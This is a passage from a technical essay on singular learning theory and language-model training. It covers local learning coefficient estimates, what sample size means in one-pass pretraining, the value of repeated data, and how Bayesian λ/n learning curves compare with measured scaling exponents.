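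The quadratic formula gives more direct evidence than the bound that a higher t makes rare patterns visible. The bound alone does not show this, because the estimates may stay close even when the bound is large. In the quadratic formula, a pattern's contribution to curvature is proportional to its frequency, and a direction starts to count when its curvature exceeds about γ/t. If one pattern is ten times rarer than another and acts on the weights in the same way, t/γ must be ten times larger for it to count. Resolution therefore depends on the pull as well as on β. For a fixed pull, a higher t also increases the gradient term, just as a larger n makes small slopes matter in the local free energy.

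### Measuring loss against the model's own predictions

One could also construct a loss by reducing the partly learned mode to the strength the checkpoint has learned, rather than keeping or removing it. The checkpoint would then be a minimum of that loss. Doing this for every pattern amounts to replacing the text distribution with the checkpoint's own predictions.

Ji and colleagues use such a loss, keeping the contexts from the data but taking the next-token probabilities from the checkpoint w\*. Their loss is

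K(w) = average over contexts x of KL(p(·|x, w\*) ‖ p(·|x, w)).

Every checkpoint w\*, however early in training, exactly minimizes the KL divergence between its own output distribution and the model's distribution at weights w, because this divergence is never negative and is zero at w = w\*. The gradient at w\* is therefore zero, and the Hessian there is the Fisher information matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. With this divergence as the loss, the estimate of the local learning coefficient cannot be negative. Watanabe's condition of relatively finite variance also holds, because w\* reproduces the target distribution exactly.

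This loss can be used to measure how much the weights can change before the model's predictions on these contexts change. In Bayesian terms, the coefficient describes learning from data that the checkpoint generated. If the coefficient is λ, a Bayesian learner trying to match the checkpoint would have an expected excess loss of λ/n after n examples. The coefficient would not predict how well the learner models real text.

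An exact identity shows what the substitution leaves out:

L(w) − L(w\*) = K(w) + R(w),

where R(w) is the average over contexts of

Σ [p(y|x, w\*) − q(y|x)] · log(p(y|x, w)/p(y|x, w\*)),

with the sum over next tokens y. If the checkpoint's predictions match the text distribution, R is zero and K equals the excess loss. Otherwise, R contains the whole slope at the checkpoint and can contain part of the curvature. One could evaluate K and L on the same samples, and t times the average of R would then show how much of the ordinary estimate comes from the model's errors.

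Without R, the loss does not measure accuracy. In the colour language, the best model has w = 0.405 and predicts "car" after "red" with probability 0.6, while a model with w = −0.405 reverses the association. Both models have zero loss and a curvature of 0.24 when each is measured against its own predictions. Internal model selection depends on both the losses and the coefficients of competing solutions, so an analysis based only on K cannot predict when the posterior would move from one solution to another.

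The exact coefficient is also nearly useless for comparing checkpoints. Ji and colleagues prove that if the rank of the Jacobian (the number of independent ways in which small weight changes affect the predictions) is constant near the checkpoint, the LLC is half the rank. For a network with smooth activation functions and a fixed, finite set of contexts, the rank is at its maximum except on a set of parameters with zero volume, and it is constant near any parameter where it reaches that maximum. The exact LLC is therefore the same at almost every parameter, trained or not. Any difference between typical checkpoints must come from estimates at a finite t, where very shallow directions do not yet count.

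The measurements in Pythia-1B are far from this limit. Above t/γ = 1,000,000, the number of curved directions grows even faster than Ji and colleagues found below that value, by factors of 6.7 and 8.4 over the next two tenfold increases in t/γ. In a separate experiment at t/γ = 10, they sampled each of the 144 components with an algorithm that accepts or rejects every proposed move, and all the estimates converged. Ranking the components by LLC estimate gave almost the same order as ranking them by the trace of the Fisher matrix, with a correlation of 0.997. At that setting, the LLC estimate therefore measured little more than total curvature, even with an exact minimum and a reliable sampler.

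The loss still depends on the data through the choice of contexts. Ji and colleagues prove that reweighting the contexts by factors bounded above and away from zero leaves the exact local learning coefficient (LLC) unchanged, though finite estimates can change. On synthetic bracket strings, removing components with higher estimates tended to change the predictions more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

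## What sample size means when each example is seen once

Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian learning as n, the number of independent examples, goes to infinity. In work on language models, n can mean the number of examples the optimizer has used so far, the number in the whole training set, the number in the dataset used to estimate the LLC, or the factor multiplying β in the sampling scale nβ.

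The number of examples used so far grows during training, but the size of the estimation set and the n in nβ do not have to. If nβ stays fixed, the size of the estimation set affects only how precisely Lₙ approximates the population loss. The n in nβ need not be a count of anything, because changing β can offset any change in n. Hoogland and colleagues kept nβ fixed for their language models, so a curve of their estimates over training shows how the estimates differ between weights at one sampling scale, not how a posterior changes as n grows.

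### Tokens and contexts

Watanabe's theory assumes independent examples, but the tokens in a document depend on one another, so we can treat a whole context as one example. The negative log-probability of a context is the sum of its next-token losses, so the term nL in the free energy is the same whether n counts tokens or contexts. But if each context has 4,096 tokens, the term λ log n is larger by λ log 4,096, or about 8.3λ, when n counts tokens. This difference does not grow with n, so the bounded remainder in Watanabe's expansion absorbs it, but calculations that drop the remainder will give different answers in the two units.

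Hoogland and colleagues take n to be the number of contexts but average the loss over the positions in each context, so a whole context has the weight of one average token. Rescaling a loss leaves the learning coefficient unchanged, although it changes the posterior at any given n. They also tried a loss that is strictly a negative log-likelihood, and their LLC estimates barely changed.

Dependence between tokens matters less for a model that predicts perfectly, because the gradient on each token has mean zero given the preceding tokens, so the gradients on successive tokens are uncorrelated. An unfinished model lacks this property. If it has not yet learned French, for example, every token of a French document may push the weights in a similar direction, and 4,096 such tokens carry less information than 4,096 independent ones. Whole contexts are not fully independent either, because Donaghy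 and colleagues joined documents end to end before cutting the text into contexts, so a long document can fill several.

### The argument that n plays no role

Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, argues that Bayesian inference has little to offer one-pass training. On a fixed dataset, a flexible network can minimize the empirical loss by assigning probability one to each input's observed label. Bayesian averaging reduces this overfitting by considering other distributions that could have produced the data. In one-pass training, each batch's loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss, so SGD with small enough steps finds a local minimum of the population loss. There is no fixed empirical loss to overfit, and the sample size n does not appear in the objective.

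The argument requires each new example to be independent of the current weights, given the true distribution. This fails in a second epoch, because the weights already depend on the example. *Stochastic Differential Equations Models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien, 2024) draws the same distinction for linear regression. If SGD samples at random from n stored examples instead of taking fresh ones, its path departs from the one-pass path after order n steps. After n draws, about 37% of them have been repeats. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) does not distinguish training loss from test loss in the one-pass case, because a fresh batch has the same expected loss as a test set. In its model, the gap between the two losses grows gradually as training reuses data.

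Real pretraining only approximately meets the requirement that each example be a fresh draw from a fixed population. Web text contains near-copies that deduplication misses. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a filter for PDF documents that targets pairs with at least 75% similarity, so looser copies can remain. The population can also change during a run. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, the share of English web text fell from 50.3% to 36.4% between the first and second stages, while the share of German rose from 7.2% to 15.3%, so the two stages minimized different population losses.

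A larger gap in the argument is that unbiased gradients do not determine how close a finite run gets to the minimum. Suppose each example x is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and the model's only parameter, w, is an estimate of the mean that starts at 0. Each SGD step adds η(x − w) to w, where η is the learning rate, and the excess loss is ½(w − 1)². After 100 examples, the expected excess loss is 0.069 at η = 0.01, because w is still approaching 1, and 0.026 at η = 0.1, because w keeps fluctuating around 1. The best constant learning rate, about 0.03, gives 0.009.

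A Bayesian forecaster with a standard Gaussian prior has an expected excess loss of 0.005 after the same 100 examples, which is λ/n with λ = 1/2. SGD can match this with a learning rate of 1/(i + 1) on the i-th example, but that rate depends on how many examples have been seen. The result therefore still depends on n, even though Aitchison's argument removes n from the objective. At a fixed batch size, n also determines how many updates the optimizer can make.

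### The free energy as a sum over one pass

The best reply to Aitchison's argument is that the free energy itself describes a single pass through the data. Let Zᵢ be the integral of the prior times the likelihood of the first i examples. Then Z₀ = 1 and Fₙ = −log Zₙ, which we can write as

Fₙ = −Σ log(Zᵢ/Zᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to n.

The posterior after i − 1 examples is the prior times their likelihood, divided by Zᵢ₋₁. Therefore

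Zᵢ/Zᵢ₋₁ = ∫ p(xᵢ|w) pᵢ₋₁(w) dw = p(xᵢ|x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

which is the probability that the Bayesian forecaster gives to example i after learning from the earlier ones. The free energy is the sum of the forecaster's losses on each next example:

Fₙ = −Σ log p(xᵢ|x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

If a coin's probability of heads, θ, has a uniform prior and three tosses come up heads, heads, tails, the forecaster gives those outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4 in turn. Their product is 1/12, which is also the integral of θ²(1 − θ) from 0 to 1.

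The identity is exact for every n and does not require the optimizer to have reached a minimum or equilibrated. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) describes the sum as the area under a Bayesian learner's training curve. The identity also explains the logarithm in Watanabe's expansion. If the expected excess loss after i examples is about λ/i, its sum over n examples is about λ log n.

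Information theorists call such a sum a prequential code length. Suppose Alice wants to send data to Bob, and both start with the same model and training procedure. Alice encodes the first example in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. Both then train on that example and use the updated model for the next one. Their models stay identical, so Alice never needs to send the weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that this method compressed the labels of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to 4.1 kilobits, about 2% of their uncompressed size.

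In one-pass training, the training log already contains the code length of the data. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) explains that a batch of B examples with average loss L takes B·L to encode, so the total is the area under the loss curve. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits this area at the final model's loss. The part below is the code length of the data under that model, and the part above is an estimate of the model's own description length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the upper part the regret and uses it as a complexity penalty. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a different code, which encodes a parameter setting first and then the data, and proves that the LLC appears in the extra length of that code.

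### What changes when SGD makes the predictions

The area under an SGD curve is a valid code length, but it is not the free energy. Lyle and colleagues calculate the difference for an intermediate case, in which a single random draw from the posterior makes each prediction instead of the posterior average. The expected loss on example i then rises by

KL(pᵢ₋₁ ‖ pᵢ),

the divergence between the posteriors before and after the example. In the Gaussian example this is about 1/(2i) on average, so the total excess over n examples roughly doubles from ½ log n to log n.

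SGD adds errors of its own. Over 10,000 examples in the Gaussian model, the Bayesian forecaster's total loss is about 4.6 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than that of a forecaster who knows the true mean. For SGD at a constant learning rate of 0.03, the excess is about 84 nats, and it varies with the learning rate. The free energy depends only on the model, the prior and the data, not on the order of the examples.

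For linear models and infinitely wide networks, Lyle and colleagues obtain exact posterior samples by drawing weights from the prior and running gradient descent to convergence on the examples seen so far. These samples give a bound on the free energy, but the procedure differs from taking one step per batch. They only conjecture that a similar mechanism operates in ordinary networks trained with SGD, though in their experiments the sum of training losses helped predict final test accuracy.

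A rough calculation for OPEN-1B shows that treating the area as a free energy could be misleading. If the model's training loss followed the power law fitted earlier to the held-out loss, the area above the final loss would be about 50 billion nats. Setting this equal to λ log n, with n = 400 billion tokens, gives λ ≈ 1.9 billion, but λ at an interior minimum can be at most half the number of parameters, or 0.8 billion. This does not contradict Watanabe's theorem, because the neglected remainder can also be very large in a model this size. The area also includes the excess loss from slow optimization, so it gives no usable estimate of λ.

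The area is also an unreliable measure of training speed. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) relays an objection from Lotfi and colleagues that the first few predictions can decide which model has the lower free energy. For instance, a model that loses 12 nats on its first example and nothing afterwards has learned everything from one example, but its total loss is higher than that of a model that loses 2 nats on the first example and 0.1 on each of the next 50.

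### Critical sample sizes and training stages

Internal model selection moves the posterior from one solution to another at a critical value of n. In the autoencoder that Chen and colleagues analysed, the hexagon's loss is 0.02055 lower than the pentagon's, and its learning coefficient is 1.5 higher. Setting the two free energies equal and ignoring the remainder gives

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n,

so n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues also approximate the contribution of their Gaussian prior, which favours the pentagon because its weights are smaller. This adds 2.75 to the right-hand side and raises the critical n to 601. When they sampled the posterior, the hexagon took over between 600 and 700 examples. Even with only 18 parameters, a constant term shifted the prediction by about a third.

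SGD often moves in the same direction as the posterior does when the sample size n grows, from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that each jump SGD makes between solutions corresponds to a posterior transition between the same two solutions at some n. Hoogland and colleagues describe the connection as an analogy and use it to divide training into stages. Their small language model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases, and later formed attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

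The autoencoder experiments show why training steps cannot stand in for n. The training set had 1,000 examples, and SGD passed over it 4,500 times. At n = 1,000 the posterior already favours the hexagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move there from the pentagon. It sometimes moved to a variant of the pentagon with a loss of 0.06180 and a coefficient of 8.5. The hexagon has the same coefficient and a lower loss. With the prior terms included, its free energy at n = 1,000 is about 11 nats lower, so it should have tens of thousands of times the variant's posterior mass. A region's posterior mass does not depend on whether SGD can reach it from its current position.

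In one-pass training, n grows with the number of steps, but the posterior and the optimizer can still change on very different timescales. Suppose a new ability lowers a language model's loss by 0.01 nats per token and raises λ by 1,000. Ignoring the remainder, the critical n is about 1.4 million tokens. A single Instella batch contained nearly 17 million, so a posterior could favour the new ability before the optimizer had made one update. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues allow for this difference, since they hypothesize only that SGD at step t resembles the posterior at some n that grows with t. However, the timing of a stage cannot test their hypothesis without a rule for converting t into n.

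The order of the transitions is a better test. Chen and colleagues show that if the constant terms are equal, each posterior transition must lower the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before it. In their SGD runs, the move from a square solution to the pentagon lowered the loss by about 0.018 per unit of λ, and the move from the pentagon to its variant lowered it by 0.005. This fits the prediction, though two transitions in a toy model are not much evidence.

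### How developers repeat data

Many recent pretraining runs repeat some of their data. OPEN-1B is an exception because it used only 89% of each source. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* lists two to six epochs for the high-quality and synthetic sources in its first stage, 8.4 for one pool of German web text, and none for the medium-quality web text. The chosen sources contained about 16.4 trillion distinct tokens, or about 23 trillion with repeats, and training used about 20 trillion of those.

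Developers also repeat data when they have more than they need. The Olmo 3 team built a six-trillion-token training mix from a pool of over nine trillion, repeating the best web text up to seven times instead of using more of the rest. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports four epochs on 570 billion high-quality tokens, because the developers had found that this could work better than one pass over a larger, lower-quality corpus. But *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies excessive repetition of high-value subsets as a bottleneck in training its first model. Such a run has no single n, since it may use half of one source and go through another eight times.

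### How much later epochs add

The usual starting point for work on repeated data is a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes it as finding that repeating data for up to about four epochs does negligible harm, and that gains remain worthwhile up to about 16 epochs and end at 40. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the underlying formula, in which the contribution of repeated tokens decays exponentially, so the amount of effective data has a ceiling however many epochs follow.

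Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for one to 16 epochs, using 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter. For each repeated run, they found how many fresh tokens would give the same loss in one epoch. If U is the number of distinct tokens, D the total including repeats and U′ this fresh equivalent, the average value of a repeated token is

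(U′ − U)/(D − U).

In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. Over eight epochs, the average value of a repeated token was zero or below at 5 training tokens per parameter but about 0.65 at 300. The average fell to one half at roughly 2.7r^0.24 epochs, where r is the number of training tokens per parameter, with little dependence on model size. This gives about 5.5 epochs at r = 20 and 10.6 at r = 300.

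The second-epoch result is hard to reconcile with the idea that SGD conditions on its data as a Bayesian would. A Bayesian who knows that the second epoch repeats the first learns nothing from it, but repeated tokens were nearly as useful to SGD as fresh ones. Early in training, the loss therefore depends mainly on how many tokens the optimizer has processed, and the number of distinct tokens becomes important only after several epochs.

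The order of the training data also affects the loss, whereas reordering independent examples would leave a posterior unchanged. Chai and Xiong found that, for the same number of distinct tokens and epochs, finishing all the repeats of one portion of the data before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

More repetition can eventually do harm, which a law based on effective data cannot represent. About a quarter of the repeated runs for which Chai and Xiong had a comparison ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same distinct tokens. They fit the cost of repetition, relative to fresh data at equal compute, with

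0.0203 · z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1)N/U,

R is the number of epochs and N is the number of parameters. With U fixed, each repeat harms a larger model more. In a separate set of runs, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with two billion. If U grows in proportion to N, the best number barely changes. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested one high-quality domain at a time, mixed with fresh web text, and found that the best repetition count also differs substantially between domains.

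In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained on only 10 to 100 million distinct tokens. Validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. They also analyse a simplified model in which training is "effectively online" at first, meaning the one-pass theory still describes it well. Overfitting becomes possible once the best model size for the available compute is comparable to the number of examples.

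Aitchison's argument implies that methods resembling Bayesian averaging should become useful again once training repeats data, and the evidence supports this. Averaging the outputs of independently trained models resembles averaging over a posterior, although the models are not posterior samples. Yang and colleagues found that this averaging reduced the late rise in validation loss, and that four models together beat one model of twice the width by 0.16 nats per token at equal compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, combined such averaging with larger models, more epochs and a weight decay 30 times the usual value. With 200 million tokens, they estimate that their baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the same loss as this recipe. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, report a smaller gain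 from randomly masking parts of the input, which they estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct data.

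## Bayesian learning curves and measured scaling exponents

The free energy Fₙ is the total loss of a Bayesian forecaster that predicts n examples one at a time, so Watanabe's expansion of Fₙ implies a learning curve on which the excess loss falls as 1/n. The excess loss of language models falls much more slowly as the training data grow, and it is often too large to fit the 1/n law with any possible learning coefficient.

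### The λ/n law

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) derives the law by subtracting one free energy from the next. Averaged over datasets, the leading terms of Fₙ are nL(w₀) + λ log n, so the forecaster's expected loss on example n + 1 is

E Fₙ₊₁ − E Fₙ ≈ L(w₀) + λ log((n + 1)/n) ≈ L(w₀) + λ/n.

The excess loss over L(w₀), the lowest loss in the model class, is λ/n. For a coin of unknown bias, λ = 1/2, so after 1,000 tosses the forecaster's expected loss on the next toss is about 0.0005 nats higher than that of someone who knows the bias.

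Subtraction alone does not prove the law, because a bounded remainder in Fₙ can still change by an amount of order 1/n from one example to the next. Watanabe's theorem on the excess loss does prove it. The theorem assumes independent examples, a loss that is analytic near the solution, a prior that is positive and continuous there, and relatively finite variance. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* also adopts the first three conditions. The model class need not contain the true distribution, and *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) proves results about the free energy that cover this case.

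The law describes predictions averaged over the ordinary posterior. A single draw from the posterior has a larger excess. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) notes that the asymptotic behaviour changes at other temperatures. The law also holds only for a fixed model as n goes to infinity. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls the theory "inherently asymptotic" and develops bounds for finite samples, because the original theorems don't specify how large n must be for them to be accurate.

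### Data exponents in language models

To measure how loss depends on data, researchers train many models of different sizes on different numbers of tokens and fit a formula to the final losses. The most widely used formula comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a fixed model, the lowest loss that this formula allows is E + A/N^α, so B/D^β is the excess loss. The λ/n law requires β = 1.

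The Chinchilla study trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and reported β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and obtained β = 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. They found that the optimizer used for the original fit had stopped too early, and that the Chinchilla paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

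Newer fits give similar values. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to two large grids of training runs and obtained exponents of 0.24 for Farseer, a published grid, and 0.31 for their own SK-Grid. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports 0.32 for language models' loss on words from a checklist of children's vocabulary. A hundredfold increase in data would cut the excess loss by a factor of 100 if the exponent were 1, but cuts it by a factor of only 5.4 with an exponent of 0.37 and 3 with an exponent of 0.24.

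Videau and colleagues also show that the Chinchilla formula is wrong in a way that matters here. It assumes that the benefit of more data doesn't depend on the size of the model, but in their grids the two interact. They fit

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

instead, with k between 0.31 and 0.45. On SK-Grid, this reduced the average error for the largest held-out runs from 5.2% to 0.7%.

With this formula, the data exponent depends on model size. For an infinitely large model, the excess loss falls with exponent βk, which is 0.16 for Farseer and 0.20 for SK-Grid. For a model of fixed finite size, the exponent rises towards β (0.39 for Farseer and 0.63 for SK-Grid) as the data term b becomes small beside the size term a, because (a + b)^k − a^k is then close to k·a^(k−1)·b. The λ/n law concerns a fixed model, so it should be compared with these larger exponents. For a model with one billion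 parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the SK-Grid fit gives a local exponent of about 0.54. The better formula therefore brings the measured exponent closer to the λ/n law's value of 1, but a large gap remains.

### The comparison in numbers

If the λ/n law held, multiplying the excess loss by n would give λ, which is at most d/2 for d parameters. The table compares this product with d/2 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and for a smaller model.

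| Fit | Parameters | Tokens | Excess loss (nats per token) | n × excess | d/2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, exponent 0.28 as printed | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 230 billion | 35 billion | 6.5 |
| Chinchilla, exponent 0.2849 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.142 | 200 billion | 35 billion | 5.7 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.075 | 105 billion | 35 billion | 3.0 |
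| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.197 | 20 billion | 0.5 billion | 39 |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid | 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.17 | 17 billion | 0.5 billion | 34 |

The product exceeds the limit in every row. The first three rows are weaker evidence than the last two because they extrapolate beyond the largest models and datasets used in the fit. In the third row, the excess is 0.05 nats above the highest value the law allows, and the standard error of the floor E alone is 0.03. For the smaller model, the difference is about 0.19 nats, and its size and token count are within the ranges of both studies.

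Every row also depends on a loss floor that no run has reached. For four published sets of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for other parameter values that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fit. These alternatives gave predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss at a much larger scale that differed by factors of 14 to 146. A single fitted exponent or floor therefore deserves little trust outside the range of the data.

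The OPEN-1B run can be used to test the λ/n law without fitting a loss floor. The model has 1.6 billion parameters, so λ is at most 0.8 billion, and the law predicts that the loss would fall by at most 0.002 nats between 200 and 400 billion tokens. The held-out loss fell by 0.05 nats. Some of that drop may come from the declining learning rate, which has no counterpart in Bayesian inference, but the drop is 25 times the law's maximum.

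Dependence between tokens doesn't explain the discrepancy, because n times the excess loss, like the nL term in the free energy, is the same whether n counts tokens or contexts. Using separate runs isn't a problem either, because the λ/n law compares learners that have received different amounts of data, and separate runs that each complete a learning-rate schedule provide a better comparison than checkpoints from one run.

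The remaining possibilities are that n is too small for the asymptotic law to hold, or that SGD leaves excess loss that a Bayesian learner would have removed. The measurements show that the λ/n law can't predict the loss of these models, but they don't contradict Watanabe's theorem, which doesn't cover finite n or SGD.

### A learning coefficient that grows with n

A simple Bayesian model shows how the excess loss can fall slowly for a very long time before the 1/n law takes over. Consider linear regression with unit noise, a Gaussian prior of precision γ in each direction, and true weights drawn from that prior. If direction i has curvature hᵢ, its posterior variance after n examples is about 1/(γ + nhᵢ), so the expected excess loss of the posterior mean is

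½ Σ hᵢ/(γ + nhᵢ) = (1/n) · Σ ½ nhᵢ/(γ + nhᵢ).

The last sum is the soft count of curved directions that the LLC estimator returns at an exact quadratic minimum when the sampling scale is set to n. It acts as an effective learning coefficient. As n grows, the count includes flatter directions.

Suppose that hᵢ = i^(−1.5) and γ = 1. Directions up to about i = n^(2/3) then count, the effective coefficient is about 1.2n^(2/3), and the excess loss falls as n^(−1/3), close to the measured exponents. The 1/n law begins only when n is well above d^1.5. For 70 billion parameters, d^1.5 is about 1.9 × 10^16 examples, or 13,000 times Chinchilla's token count.

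As a rough comparison, the growth of the soft count in Ji and colleagues' curvature spectrum for Pythia-1B would correspond to an excess loss that falls with exponent 0.4 at first, then about 0.17 and then about 0.08 as n increases. The spectrum therefore doesn't predict a single exponent. It also describes curvature around a trained model on a narrow task.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby developed a general version of this idea in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, long before language models. They study predictive information, the mutual information between a sequence's past and its future. Its rate of growth with the number of observations n is the learning curve, which is the excess loss of an ideal predictor. If there are K parameters to learn, the predictive information grows as (K/2) log n, so each new example contributes about K/(2n). If the number of parameters that the data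 can determine grows as n^ν, each example contributes about n^(ν−1), so an excess loss that falls as n^(−1/3) corresponds to ν = 2/3.

They illustrated the possible behaviours with simulated chains of one billion spins, which are binary variables that influence one another. When the interaction between neighbours was fixed, there was nothing further to learn, so the predictive information stayed constant. When they redrew the interaction's strength every 400,000 spins, an observer could learn one number within each stretch, and the predictive information grew logarithmically. When spins interacted at many different distances, it grew as a power law, because longer observations revealed weaker interactions.

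The power-law case has no finite learning coefficient. Bialek and colleagues consider a class of models in which the density of solutions with excess loss ε falls as exp(−B/ε^μ) as ε shrinks, which is faster than any power of ε. The posterior concentrates near the ε that minimizes nε + B/ε^μ, where the first term penalizes less accurate solutions and the second penalizes rarer ones. This ε is proportional to n^(−1/(μ+1)), so μ = 2 gives an exponent of 1/3. A network with d parameters has a learning coefficient of at most d/2, so it can behave this way only over a limited range of ε.

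Bialek and colleagues suspected that language belongs to the power-law class, and newer measurements support this. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) used four language models to estimate the mutual information between adjacent stretches of text in books and scientific papers. The mutual information grew as a power of the stretches' length over three orders of magnitude, with nearly the same exponent for every model. This exponent describes what a reader can learn within a document, whereas a pretraining curve depends on patterns shared across documents, so the two exponents may differ.

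A growing coefficient can explain the slope of the measured curves more easily than their height. In the linear model, each direction contributes at most 1/2, so n times the excess loss is at most d/2 for any curvatures and sample size. The measured losses exceed this limit. A Bayesian learner would need a prior that gives the truth low probability, or a model that is far from linear in its parameters, to do the same.

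### Skills and spectral modes learned in turn

A smooth power law can also be the sum of many abrupt improvements. In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a learner meets situations whose frequencies follow a Zipf-like law, with the k-th most common having probability proportional to k^(−(1+β)). Suppose the learner masters a situation when it first occurs. After n examples, it has met most situations with probability above 1/n, which are those up to about k = n^(1/(1+β)). The total probability of the rest is proportional to k^(−β), so the remaining error falls as

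n^(−β/(1+β)).

When β = 1/2, the exponent is 1/3, and a thousandfold increase in data multiplies the number of mastered situations by 100 and divides the remaining error by 10. The same formula appeared separately in research on debugging, assembly and repair work, and in the theory of language models.

This account fits internal model selection well. A rare skill reduces the average loss by less than a common one, so if both add the same amount to the learning coefficient, the posterior concentrates on parameters that implement the rare skill at a larger n. Each transition can be consistent with singular learning theory while the total loss follows a power law with an exponent much smaller than 1.

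But a power law is weak evidence for such transitions. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) proves power-law learning curves for networks that learn single features in sudden steps, given power laws in the data and a very small initialization. It also notes that such steps can add up to any decreasing curve. The observed exponent then reflects the distribution of the steps, which has to come from outside the theory.

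Kernel methods, which learn a weighted combination of fixed features, have the same difficulty. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives the exponent 2s/(2s + 1/β) for kernel regression, where β is the rate at which the feature variances decay and s measures the smoothness of the target. With β = 1.5, an exponent of 1/3 requires s = 1/6. Almost any measured exponent can be reproduced by some choice of s and β, so agreement means little unless s and β are measured independently.

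*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) carries out such a test. Two properties of the text enter the prediction. The uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit as the context length to the power −γ, and correlations between tokens weaken with distance to the power −β. With P training tokens, sampling noise hides correlations smaller than about P^(−1/2), so the useful context extends to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). The excess loss therefore falls with exponent

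γ/(2β).

For instance, γ = 0.5 and β = 1 would give an exponent of 0.25. The predicted exponents matched the learning curves of trained models for several context lengths, with no parameter adjusted to fit those curves. This is better evidence than a good fit with free exponents, although γ comes from the losses of trained models. In the formula, the slow decline is a property of the text, and the learning coefficient of the network at a minimum does not appear.

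### Limits set by optimization time

In one-pass training, more data also means more optimizer steps, unless the batch size grows in proportion. A curve of loss against tokens may therefore measure how fast the optimizer reduces the loss.

Bordelon and colleagues separate the effects of time and data in a linear model with random features. The k-th feature has variance k^(−b) and accounts for k^(−a) of the initial loss. After training for time t, the model has learned features up to about k = t^(1/b), so with unlimited data the loss falls as t^(−(a−1)/b). With unlimited time and P examples, the loss falls as P^(−min(a−1, 2b)). If a = b = 1.5, the time exponent is 1/3 and the data exponent is 1/2. When training time and the number of examples increase together, the slower term dominates, so the loss falls with exponent 1/3 rather than 1/2.

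Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the loss of language models falls with training time in the same way whatever the details of the text. They attribute this to softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. When the correct probabilities are close to zero or one, the gradients shrink as the network improves, and the reducible loss falls as τ^(−1/3), where τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The rate of improvement is then proportional to the fourth power of the remaining loss, so halving that loss slows progress 16-fold. Each halving requires an eightfold increase in τ. Liu and Gore conclude that pretraining may be limited by the number of steps, and that reusing data could lower the loss further.

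Their evidence is good but does not settle the exponent. After they subtracted a fitted final loss for each Pythia model, the training curves fell on a common line with exponent 1/3. They also fitted the Chinchilla and Farseer runs with the exponent fixed at 1/3, leaving out Chinchilla runs with too little training. Videau and colleagues obtained 0.24 from the Farseer runs when they let the exponent vary, and the coupled formula gives different values again. These differences are unsurprising, since Mlodozeniec and Frei found that runs over a limited range can support quite different exponents.

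The experiments on repeated data support the view that the number of training steps limits learning early on. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens are worth nearly as much as fresh ones in a second epoch, which makes little sense if information about the text is the bottleneck.

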